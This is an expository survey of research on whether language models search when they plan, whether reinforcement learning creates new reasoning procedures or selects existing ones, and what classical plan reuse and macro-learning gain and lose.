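A model that writes "let me check" may still be repeating a solution it remembers. Planning researchers test for this by changing the names in a problem. A formal planning task lists each possible action, the conditions it requires and its effects. A planning program treats the names as arbitrary labels, so it solves the task equally well if "pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". Drew McDermott introduced such disguised tasks at a planning competition in 1998 to check that the programs did not depend on particular puzzles.

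Early language models failed this test. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group, reported a "catastrophic drop in performance" after renaming and concluded that the models were matching patterns. The group's benchmark, PlanBench, made the test standard. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model trained on ordinary planning tasks produced no valid plans for a disguised Blocksworld. It tended to write the original Blocksworld actions instead of using the new names, which is strong evidence of recall.

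Those results no longer describe the best models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains. Some are far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks instead of at most five. The models had no tools and received each task twice, once with its usual names and once with random strings in their place. A program checked every plan. The comparison included LAMA, a planning program long used as a baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 planning competition.

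| Solver | Solved with usual names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The planners ran for up to 30 minutes on a single processor core, while the language models needed far more computing power. Still, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks after the renaming, so familiar words can't explain most of its success.

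The model could still have recognised the puzzles by their structure. Its working often identified Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains despite the random names, but never the remaining four. It lost seven of the 104 tasks in the recognised domains and seven of the 141 in the others. If recognition had kept its score up, it should have lost more tasks in the domains it did not identify.

Older models remain sensitive to names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B on the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with more and more of the names replaced. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with the usual names to 47.5% with half replaced and 40.0% with all replaced. The exact figures are uncertain with only 40 tasks, but the tasks were otherwise identical, so the names must have caused the drop.

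Success on disguised tasks shows that a model computes a plan, but the model can do so without searching. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks with a simple best method, which is to clear the blocks above each target and then stack the targets. In one task, the model had to put block 3 on block 16. There were seven blocks above block 3 and three above block 16. Clearing each of these ten blocks takes two actions, and moving block 3 takes two more, for a total of 22.

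In the tasks it solved, the model used about 47 tokens of working per action in the shortest plan, whatever the size of the problem. Bohnet and colleagues take this as a sign that it simulates the task step by step, and describe the process as a search algorithm run in text. But if the model were trying many alternatives, its working should also grow with the number of alternatives, not only with the length of the plan. A constant number of tokens per action looks more like a known procedure carried out carefully. The researchers saw only summaries of the working, and accept that the model may have been repeating a pattern.

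A harder version of the task supports this reading. When each tower held two target blocks, clearing one tower at a time no longer gave the shortest plan. The model still solved about 58% of the tasks, but the share it solved with the shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks, a standard method that always works but wastes moves. The planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of Bohnet and colleagues' tasks, though it had only 60 seconds for each.

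### Which valid answer comes first

A puzzle with several valid answers can reveal more about how a model explores than a puzzle with only one. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have to take seats 1, 2 and 3, and Ben can't have seat 3. Four arrangements are possible. A solver that seats people in name order and tries the lowest seat first finds Ann 1, Ben 2, Cal 3. A solver that starts with the person who has the fewest options finds Ben 1, Ann 2, Cal 3. Constraint-solving programs often use the second order because it tends to expose dead ends early.

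In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) used this idea to test six open-weight models, the largest with 117 billion parameters. They wrote 72 abstract puzzles about matching five entities to five values, each with two, four or six valid answers. They also took 48 logic-grid puzzles from ZebraLogic and removed clues until two to four answers remained. They gave each model each puzzle 32 times, with a note that any valid answer was acceptable.

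The models strongly preferred one answer per puzzle. A model that chose evenly among six valid answers would give its most common one in about 26% of 32 attempts. The models exceeded this by 28 to 47 percentage points. Any two models also had the same favourite answer on 63–91% of the abstract puzzles, compared with about 30% expected by chance. The models could still find the other answers. When Hou and Tang added facts that ruled out every answer except a rarely chosen one, the three models they studied most closely found it at least 95% of the time on average.

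The models' favourite answers mostly matched the order that starts with the fewest options. Hou and Tang recorded their predictions for 48 new puzzles before testing the models on them. Where the two orders led to different answers, 42–48% of responses from the three main models matched the fewest-options order and 11–16% matched name order. In all six models, the fewest-options order matched more responses than name order did, by 26 to 45 percentage points.

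When the prompt listed the possible values in reverse, the answer that a search would now reach first became 42 to 49 percentage points more common on the abstract puzzles and 30 to 52 points more common on the logic grids. Telling the model to try the options in a particular order made the answer that order would reach first 27 to 91 points more common. On the abstract puzzles, shuffling the presentation spread the answers much more evenly, but asking the model to choose at random had almost no effect.

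These results show that the models behave as if they try options in order and keep the first that works, but they don't identify a single search procedure. Even the best mixture of eight candidate procedures accounted for only 52–80% of the pattern of answers, and the rest looked like an even choice. The order also depends on the task. In calendar problems, five of the six models favoured the earliest possible meeting. In trip planning, a procedure that starts with the city that has the fewest possible positions did not predict the favourite answer of any of the three models that could do the task.

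The written working only partly matches the predicted search. Hou and Tang looked for the first trial assignment in the working, such as "Suppose E4 = V2". In OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter model, 18 of 23 first trials matched the prediction. In the other two models they checked, 10 of 24 and 13 of 24 did.

### Searching when the task is only to translate

Models also write out searches without being asked to. A language model used as a formaliser translates a problem into a program, which then solves it. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models as formalisers on problems involving calendars, meetings across a city, logic grids and Blocksworld. The prompt told the models not to solve the problems in their working.

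The researchers used another language model to label every paragraph of 2,000 workings. A paragraph counted as solver-like if it assigned, tested or ruled out values for the problem's unknowns. Paragraphs that only designed the program or restated the rules did not count. The model's labels matched a human's on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

Solver-like text appeared in 85% of the workings and took up 24% of all their tokens. In 77% of the workings, this text alone contained a complete answer. On the meeting problems, the average amount of solver-like text rose from 3,873 tokens for the smallest third to 10,971 for the largest, as expected of a real search. Most programs then worked out the answer again from the beginning, and only 163 of the 1,791 that ran took any part of it from the working.

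Warnings in the prompt reduced solver-like text by about a quarter. Replacing names, times and places with placeholders that received their values only when the program ran removed 97% of it in the calendar and meeting problems, without lowering accuracy. The models had apparently started solving the problems because they had concrete values to try, and the programs did not need the result.

### Does the working produce the answer?

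A model can write out a convincing search but reach its answer in some other way. Kambhampati's group tested this in 2025 by training small transformers to solve mazes, using records of A* searches as the written working. The trained models often gave a correct path after a record that broke the rules of A*. The group then trained a model with each maze paired with a record from a different maze. It did about as well as the model trained on the right records, and better on some unfamiliar types of maze. The extra tokens can therefore help even when they don't describe a valid search for the problem. But these models learned only to imitate records, so the result may not carry over to large models trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for right answers.

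There is good evidence that the written working affects the answer in larger models. When Hou and Tang had four models answer the abstract puzzles without any written working, the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. The test also required the models to fill in the answer in name order with very few tokens, which may account for some of the drop.

A second test avoids that problem. Hou and Tang cut off a model's working at different points and had the model continue 16 times from each. If the answer had been settled at the start, nearly all the continuations would have ended in the original answer, even after an early cut. In the typical case, 90% of continuations reached that answer only once the model had kept 40–80% of its working. The share that reached it jumped by 11 to 44 percentage points around the first trial assignment. The written working therefore helps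 to determine the model's answer, though this doesn't show that every step matters.

An error in the working can carry over to the program. Among Amonkar and colleagues' programs that followed a wrong answer in the working, all 19 that printed an answer without computing it were wrong. Of the 84 that ran a search of their own, 32% were right.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued that reasoning models break down in a way that a reliable algorithm would not. They gave models four kinds of puzzle that can be made as large as needed, including the Tower of Hanoi and a river crossing. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. Close to that size, the models began to write less working, although they had tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

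Alex Lawsen and others replied that some of these failures came from the test. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 discs. At ten tokens a move, the list would take more than 300,000 tokens, beyond what the models could output. Some models could instead write a short program that produced the full list. The larger river crossings had no solution, because a boat for three people can't take six or more pairs across under the puzzle's rules. Apple still scored the models as failing them.

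The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for those puzzles. The output limit explains less, because some models already failed at about ten discs, which need only 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens. Failing to carry out a long list of moves also does not show that a model cannot search, since the Tower of Hanoi has a known procedure and requires no trial and error.

Newer models get further before reaching these limits. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps without tools. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro failed most often when its working was close to the longest they observed, which suggests that it still fails partly because it runs out of room.

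### Branching without full coverage

The evidence suggests that models search in their written working, in the sense that they try alternatives, check them against the rules of the problem and go back when one fails. But it does not show that they search systematically, keeping track of what they have tried and eventually reaching every possibility.

A program that searches in a fixed order can continue from where it stopped when someone asks for another answer. Hou and Tang asked four models for a different solution after their first. On the abstract puzzles, the models almost always found one. Their answers covered 56–61% of the solutions, and two valid answers per conversation would have covered 61% on average. But the new answer was the next one in the predicted search order more often than chance in only three of eight combinations of model and puzzle type, so the models were mostly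 not resuming the same search.

There is also no evidence of completeness, the guarantee that a search will find a solution if one exists. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the planning programs overall but solved only 16 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, while LAMA solved 34. Checking is also unreliable. In Debnath and colleagues' tests, the older Qwen model offered a plan for every task, but many of the plans were wrong.

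A problem may have a solution even when a model outputs that it found none. An exhaustive solver can determine whether one exists, and a language model can write the program for it. Someone then has to check that the program actually searches, because 47 of the programs in Amonkar and colleagues' study only printed an answer, and all of those with the right answer passed the usual test of their output.

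## Does reinforcement learning create new procedures or make old ones likelier?

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new procedures, or it might only make the model use its existing ones more often. Either would raise the model's score on a benchmark that allows one attempt per problem. Researchers have argued since 2025 about which happens, partly over the evidence and partly over what counts as a new procedure.

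### How a checkable reward changes a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The verifier is a program that compares the model's final answer with a known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, often eight, and each attempt receives an advantage:

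advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. If one of eight attempts is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each wrong one gets about −0.4.

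If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the reward about the problems it most needs to learn. A solution with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt turns up in about 8% of groups of eight, while one with a 0.01% chance turns up in fewer than 0.1%.

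Self-play in Go avoids this difficulty because one of the two players wins each game, whereas a language model can fail every attempt at a hard maths problem during training.

### Measuring what a model can reach

To find out whether a model can solve a problem at all, researchers give it many attempts and calculate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model that is right 1% of the time therefore has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 0.92.

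In practice nobody knows p. Researchers sample n attempts, count the c right ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong attempts. With four attempts, one of them right, and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong attempts, so the estimate is 0.5. Putting p = 1/4 into the simpler formula would give 0.44, and that shortcut is too low on average.

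A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, so if training makes one problem much easier for a model and another much harder, it can raise pass@k at small k and lower it at large k.

| Model | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| Trained | 50% | 0.01% | 25% | 51% |

### Evidence that training selects

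Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in real models. They compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

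Yue and colleagues reported at NeurIPS 2025 that a base model could solve nearly all the problems that it solved after reinforcement learning on AIME 2024, a hard competition for American school students. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's written solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely and adds no new kinds of reasoning.

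A model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that the base model had solved, and for five of six AIME problems they found at least one sound solution. Six problems is a very small sample, but the programming results showed the same crossover, and a random guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

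Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) showed in *Select and Improve* that selection can produce large gains. They gave a small Qwen model arithmetic problems modulo 11 in which the numbers had scrambled names. In some problems, the model had to find the result from a starting number and a list of operations, which is easiest to do by working forward. In others, it had to find the starting number from the result, which is easiest to do by working backward.

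Before reinforcement learning, the researchers taught some copies of the model only a forward method, some only a backward method, and others both. All of them got about 80% of short problems right. Having both methods gave no advantage at this stage because those copies chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning on longer problems then took the copies with both methods above 95%, while the forward-only copies stopped at about 60% and the backward-only copies at about 50%. The copies with both methods had learned which one suits which problem, and no third method appeared.

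Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the same idea by steering base models. They grouped reasoning models' sentences into 5 to 15 kinds and found a steering vector for each. The base model then wrote the solutions, while the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add and when.

This recovered about 76% of the gap between base and reasoning model for four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, but only 11% for four trained by distillation, which means training on solutions written by a stronger model. So reinforcement learning seems mostly to teach a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds new ones. But the vectors may themselves carry some of the training's effect, because the researchers fitted them to the tokens the reasoning models chose.

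Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, raised the whole pass@k curve. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) reports a similar difference inside small models. Training on worked solutions brought many new attention heads into use, most of which stayed in use, while reinforcement learning brought in fewer, which came and went as the reward changed.

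### Evidence that training creates

The best-known result on the other side is ProRL, in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *RL Grokking Recipe* that ProRL expanded what the model could solve on tasks where its base model did poorly, specifically puzzles made of letters on a grid. They add that such evidence often comes from large, mixed sets of training problems, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned and why.

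Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler task in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. A model first learned a set of functions that change strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles every letter, then f turns "abc" into "cba" and g(f("abc")) is "ccbbaa". After reinforcement learning on some combinations of two functions, the model could work out combinations it had not been trained on, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model had already learned that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

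Yuan and colleagues found that the choice of training problems mattered. Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. They also argue that base models catch up when allowed many attempts (large k) only on tasks they could already do fairly well. If so, the results would depend heavily on which benchmark is used.

Other work supports training on combined problems. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding two-part maths problems to the training raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% in a 30-billion-parameter one. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the number game Countdown. Trained models could handle problems with more numbers than those in training, and expressions with new shapes. They remained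 weakest on expressions that put most of the calculation on the right-hand side, as 8/(3 − 8/3) does.

With most language models, nobody can be sure that a combination was absent from pretraining. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this problem by pretraining a transformer on a known set of symbol-rewriting steps. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

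By the three grades given at the start, these are new combinations of procedures the system already had. The models also needed some initial skill at combining procedures before reinforcement learning helped much. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions never reached 3% accuracy. A short period of supervised training on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

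In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems that the models rarely or never solved, and then ran reinforcement learning. On average, pass@256 on three maths benchmarks ended 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning left it 0.5 points below. The trained models could solve more problems, but at least some of the ability they gained came from the teacher.

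### Small gains on each step

Wang, Li and colleagues argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) that a model can gain a new ability just by making fewer mistakes. As in the 24 puzzle, the probabilities of the steps multiply, so if each of N independent steps succeeds with probability p, they all succeed with probability pᴺ. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the chance of completing eight steps from about 1.7% to 43%.

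| Steps | Success at 0.6 per step | Success within 256 attempts at 0.6 | Success at 0.9 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | over 99% | 73% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 99% | 43% |
| 14 | 0.08% | 18% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 1% | 12% |

The model with p = 0.6 could already solve the eight-step problem by the pass@256 test, so training only made the solution more likely. The same model almost never solves the twenty-step problem, even in 256 attempts, so training appears to have created an ability, although the change in the model is the same in both cases. Much of the dispute over whether training selects existing procedures or creates new ones therefore depends on how long the problems are and how many attempts researchers allow.

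Wang and colleagues tested this on four artificial systems of algebra, one based on turns of a Rubik's Cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations and tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% were solved at least one time in eight after it, with an average success rate of about 60%. Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps predicted success on the whole problem well.

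A model can fail 128 times and still have some chance of succeeding. In the paper's example, a model that has a 0.3 probability of getting each of five steps right gets all five right 0.24% of the time, so it would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had done well before.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues, who found that practice on single functions was not enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, and that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. The results may differ because the models in Wang and colleagues' study already knew how to work through an expression one operation at a time and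 mainly needed to make fewer errors. A model that does not know how to link the steps has to learn that as well.

### Replacing four tokens in a hundred

Benchmark scores don't show which changes in a model's writing produce the gain from reinforcement learning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by changing a base model's tokens as it wrote. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

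They first tried to get the same gain without training, by changing the sampling to favour solutions that the base model already gives a high probability. This helped somewhat on an easier benchmark but gave no consistent gain on AIME. If reinforcement learning only made the base model's likely solutions likelier, this method should have done better, although the limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may have lowered its scores.

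They then built a hybrid that runs both models at every step. Where both models rank the same token first, the base model samples the next token as usual. Where their top tokens differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's top token. The top tokens differed at about 4% of positions, and the hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%.

Every hybrid answer began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, so the researchers tested that word alone. Forcing the base model to start with it recovered 35% of the gain.

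| Model | pass@1 | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| Same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Hybrid | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

The replacements after the opening word added 5.2 percentage points, more than half of the whole gain. Some prompted the base model to check its work. In one successful answer, it was about to move on after adding two numbers, but the trained model's "Wait" led it to look for double counting. However, in a sample of successful answers to problems the base model had always failed, words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up only about 2% of the replacements, and about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

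Simple rules could not reproduce the trained model's choices. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" after certain formulas, pass@1 fell to 4.48%, and when they also added the "Alright" opening, it fell to 0.26%. A check helps only in the right place, and the base model did not reliably make good use of checks that a rule inserted.

The researchers also compared the models with up to 256 attempts per problem, in a separate run.

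| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model lost its lead over the base model by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, significantly more than the trained model's 61.4%, but its lead over the base model was not statistically significant. Taking most answers whole from the trained model and the rest from the base model reached only 61.45%, so the benefit came from mixing the two models within an answer. The hybrid produced 9.7 different openings in 16 answers, compared with 3.2 for the trained model and 15.6 for the base model.

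The loss of variety can therefore be partly separated from what the model learned. A trained model can do badly at large k because its answers have become too similar, even if its individual choices are useful. This weakens the argument that crossing pass@k curves show training taught nothing new.

The study doesn't prove that training created new solutions either, and Zhang and colleagues say so. The base model wrote 96% of the text, which suggests that it had most of the skills needed. But the hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the remaining 4% is about 250 choices per answer, enough to change the course of a solution many times. The comparison also counts attempts rather than computation, even though the hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's and each hybrid attempt needs both models.

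### Exploring, composing and inventing

Two sets of generated problems are designed to separate the kinds of novelty, using Boden's distinctions. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) introduced the first, *OMEGA*, which contains 40 types of maths problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 problems for each test and compared its performance before and after training.

| Kind of test | Example of training | Example of test | Effect of training on the test |
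|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring | Count the rectangles in an octagon | Count the rectangles in a 12-sided figure | Often large, but smaller on the hardest levels |
| Composing | Find common factors of whole numbers; find roots of polynomials | Find the common factor of two polynomials | Small |
| Inventing | Count words by listing cases | Count words by subtracting the impossible ones | Almost none |

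In the inventing test, the familiar method becomes impractical. Suppose someone has to count the five-letter words they can make from four copies each of a, b and c. Listing the cases takes a long time, so it is quicker to count all 3⁵ = 243 words and subtract the three that would need five copies of one letter, which leaves 240. The trained model improved at the familiar problems but rarely found such shortcuts. On matrix-rank problems, the base model had done unusually well in the inventing test, and training made it worse.

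This is good evidence that practising an old method doesn't by itself make a model switch to a new one. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can't produce a new method, because the problems never required one and so training never rewarded it.

Sun, Cao and colleagues trained models directly on unfamiliar problems in DELTA, a set of programming tasks. One family comes from the game Manufactoria, in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured symbols on a tape. The researchers invented a programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions written in it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each.

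Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, for about 100 training steps. Fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct after this, but that was enough for training to work when they returned to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

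This is probably the clearest case of a procedure that was new to the system, since the model went from solving none of the problems in the family to solving all of them. Human designers helped by choosing a reward that gave credit for partial progress. The result doesn't show whether the model found a new component or combined programming ideas it already had in a new way.

DELTA also tests how far a learned skill transfers, using programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Models trained separately on rotating containers and rotating objects could often handle both together, so they combined skills better than the models in OMEGA did. The tasks may explain the difference, because a program can often add one feature to another, while OMEGA's designers chose problems that can't be solved by applying one skill after the other. In both studies, the models did worst when the test needed a different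 kind of solution, such as noticing in DELTA that a particular starting position makes the ball repeat its path forever.

### What small open models can show

Nearly all of these experiments use open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, because researchers need the weights from before and after training. Some findings should hold at any size. For example, GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail, and errors compound over a chain of steps.

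The limits these studies found are less likely to apply to stronger base models and longer training. A stronger base model solves harder problems at least occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce, and it has more procedures that training could combine. The studies' training runs were also short. Wang and colleagues used 100 steps, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually take a model beyond what its base can do.

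Several of these studies test Qwen models on problems from public competitions, and some Qwen models were trained on well-known maths problems. A base model's success at large k may therefore include memorised solutions, which would make reinforcement learning seem to add less than it does.

The companies with the strongest models generally don't release the base versions, so outside researchers can't compare those models before and after reinforcement learning. The companies could run both versions on problems written after pretraining ended, with enough attempts to detect rare successes. Even if the base model failed every time, it might still have had a very small chance of success.

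## What is gained and lost by reusing stored solutions?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights based on successful attempts, but nobody can pick out a single solution from the weights and reuse it. A system can also store solutions outside the model as plans, code or pages of advice, which a person can read, correct or copy into another system. Reusing a stored solution saves the work of solving the same problem twice, but the system has to find the right entry and adapt it to the current problem.

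### An old plan with one new step

In case-based reasoning, the classical version of this approach, the system stores each solved problem and its solution as a case. Suppose a household robot has a stored plan for bringing someone a mug: go to the kitchen, take the mug from the shelf, go to the office, and put the mug on the desk, but today the mug is on the drying rack instead of the shelf.

1. Retrieve: the robot looks for a case with the same goal and a similar starting situation, and finds the mug plan.
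2. Adapt: it checks what each step requires. The second step needs a mug on the shelf, so the robot changes it to taking the mug from the rack.
3. Test: it runs the new plan through its model of the house, or carries it out, and checks that the mug ends up on the desk.
4. Store: it saves the new plan as another case.

A robot that can choose among ten actions at every step has 10,000 possible four-step plans but only ten options for the second step.

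The robot could also replace "shelf" with a variable, so that one stored plan covers every place a mug might be. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson added this kind of generalisation to STRIPS, an early robot planning program. STRIPS could then use all or part of an old plan as a single action in a new one.

### When adapting is harder than starting again

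Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that reuse can't guarantee such savings in general, even if the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact. Suppose some method could always adapt a plan quickly to a change that small. A planner could then start with an empty plan and an empty goal, add the facts of the real goal one by one, and adapt the plan each time. A goal with 20 facts would need only 20 quick adaptations, so planning from scratch would always be quick too, which computer scientists expect is impossible for planning problems in general.

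A second result applies only to conservative adaptation, which keeps as many steps of the old plan as possible. Nebel and Koehler constructed problems that are easy to solve from scratch but very hard to solve by conservative adaptation. In these problems, the old plan contains pairs of steps, and each step erases a mark. The new goal requires at least one mark from every pair, so the system has to drop one erasing step from each. Whether it can reach the rest of the goal depends on which marks are left. With 30 pairs, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. A planner that starts from scratch leaves out all the erasing steps, so it doesn't have to choose among these combinations.

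This result assumes that a program must keep as much of the old plan as possible, which the reuse programs of the time did not really do. They started their search from the old plan and dropped any steps that got in the way. Keeping old steps still makes sense when changing them would be disruptive, for example when drivers already have their routes for the day.

Finding the right case can also take longer than solving the problem. Eight blocks in an old problem can be matched to eight blocks in a new one in 40,320 ways, and Nebel and Koehler proved that finding the best match is hard in general. They then timed two planners that reuse plans. The first, SPA, had to build a tower of eight blocks. Adapting a stored plan never took longer than planning from scratch when the stored problem differed only in the number of blocks, but it sometimes took more than five times as long when some blocks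 also started in different stacks.

The other planner, MRL, took about as long to plan from scratch for blocks as for handling email. Reuse saved time with email but always took longer with blocks. Matching an old email problem to a new one is quicker because messages and mailboxes are different types of object, so there are fewer correspondences to check than among blocks, which are all alike. These small tests suggest that reuse saves time when the old problem has a similar structure to the new one, matching is quick and planning from scratch is slow.

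### When a growing store slows the solver

A solver can also store short sequences of actions, called macros, and treat each as one action. Finkelstein and Markovitch, in *A Selective Macro-learning Algorithm and its Application to the NxN Sliding-Tile Puzzle*, point out that every macro adds a choice at every step of the search.

| Macros in the store | Choices per step | Steps in the solution | Sequences to search, at most |
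|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 1,000,000 |
| 10, some of which fit | 20 | 4 | 160,000 |
| 100, some of which fit better | 110 | 3 | 1,331,000 |
| 10, none of which fit | 20 | 6 | 64,000,000 |

Ten macros make this search about six times faster if some of them fit and 64 times slower if none do. With 100 macros, the solution is only three steps long, but the search is slower than with no macros.

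Steven Minton studied this effect, which researchers came to call the utility problem. His early program MORRIS kept a plan fragment only if it came up often or helped with a difficult part of a problem, as Minton (1985), in *Selectively Generalizing Plans for Problem-Solving*, describes. A later program, PRODIGY, learned rules for choosing among actions. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, argues that such a rule is useful only if its total benefit exceeds the total cost of testing whether it applies. Per decision, this comes to

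utility = (saving when the rule applies × share of decisions where it applies) − cost of testing it

A rule that saves 100 milliseconds but applies to one decision in a hundred saves 1 millisecond per decision on average. If checking whether it applies takes 2 milliseconds each time, the rule slows the program down even though it is correct.

PRODIGY measured these quantities while it worked and discarded the rules that took more time than they saved. According to Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, it typically kept only about 20% of its rules. In block stacking, robot navigation and job scheduling, it solved problems two to three times as fast with those rules as with none. Most of the useful rules came from failed choices or from goals that interfered with each other, rather than from successes.

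The gains depend on the kind of problem. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* traces them to explanations that are not recursive, meaning they don't repeat the same reasoning for each extra object. The explanation "this block can't move because another is on top of it" is the same length however tall the tower is, but an explanation of why a whole tower-building plan works gets longer as the tower gets taller.

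The utility problem is mildest when a solver can look up the right stored solution directly. *Macro-Operators* (1985) describes a program that solved Rubik's Cube using a table that listed the move sequence for each situation, so the program didn't have to search among the sequences.

### Libraries that programs build for themselves

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, stores functions rather than whole solutions. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, then looks for code they share. It turns a shared piece into a named function if this reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. If three programs contain the same ten-symbol expression, writing it out each time takes 30 symbols, while defining it once and calling it three times takes about 13. For an expression that appears only once, the total would rise from 10 to 11, so DreamCoder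 would not turn it into a function.

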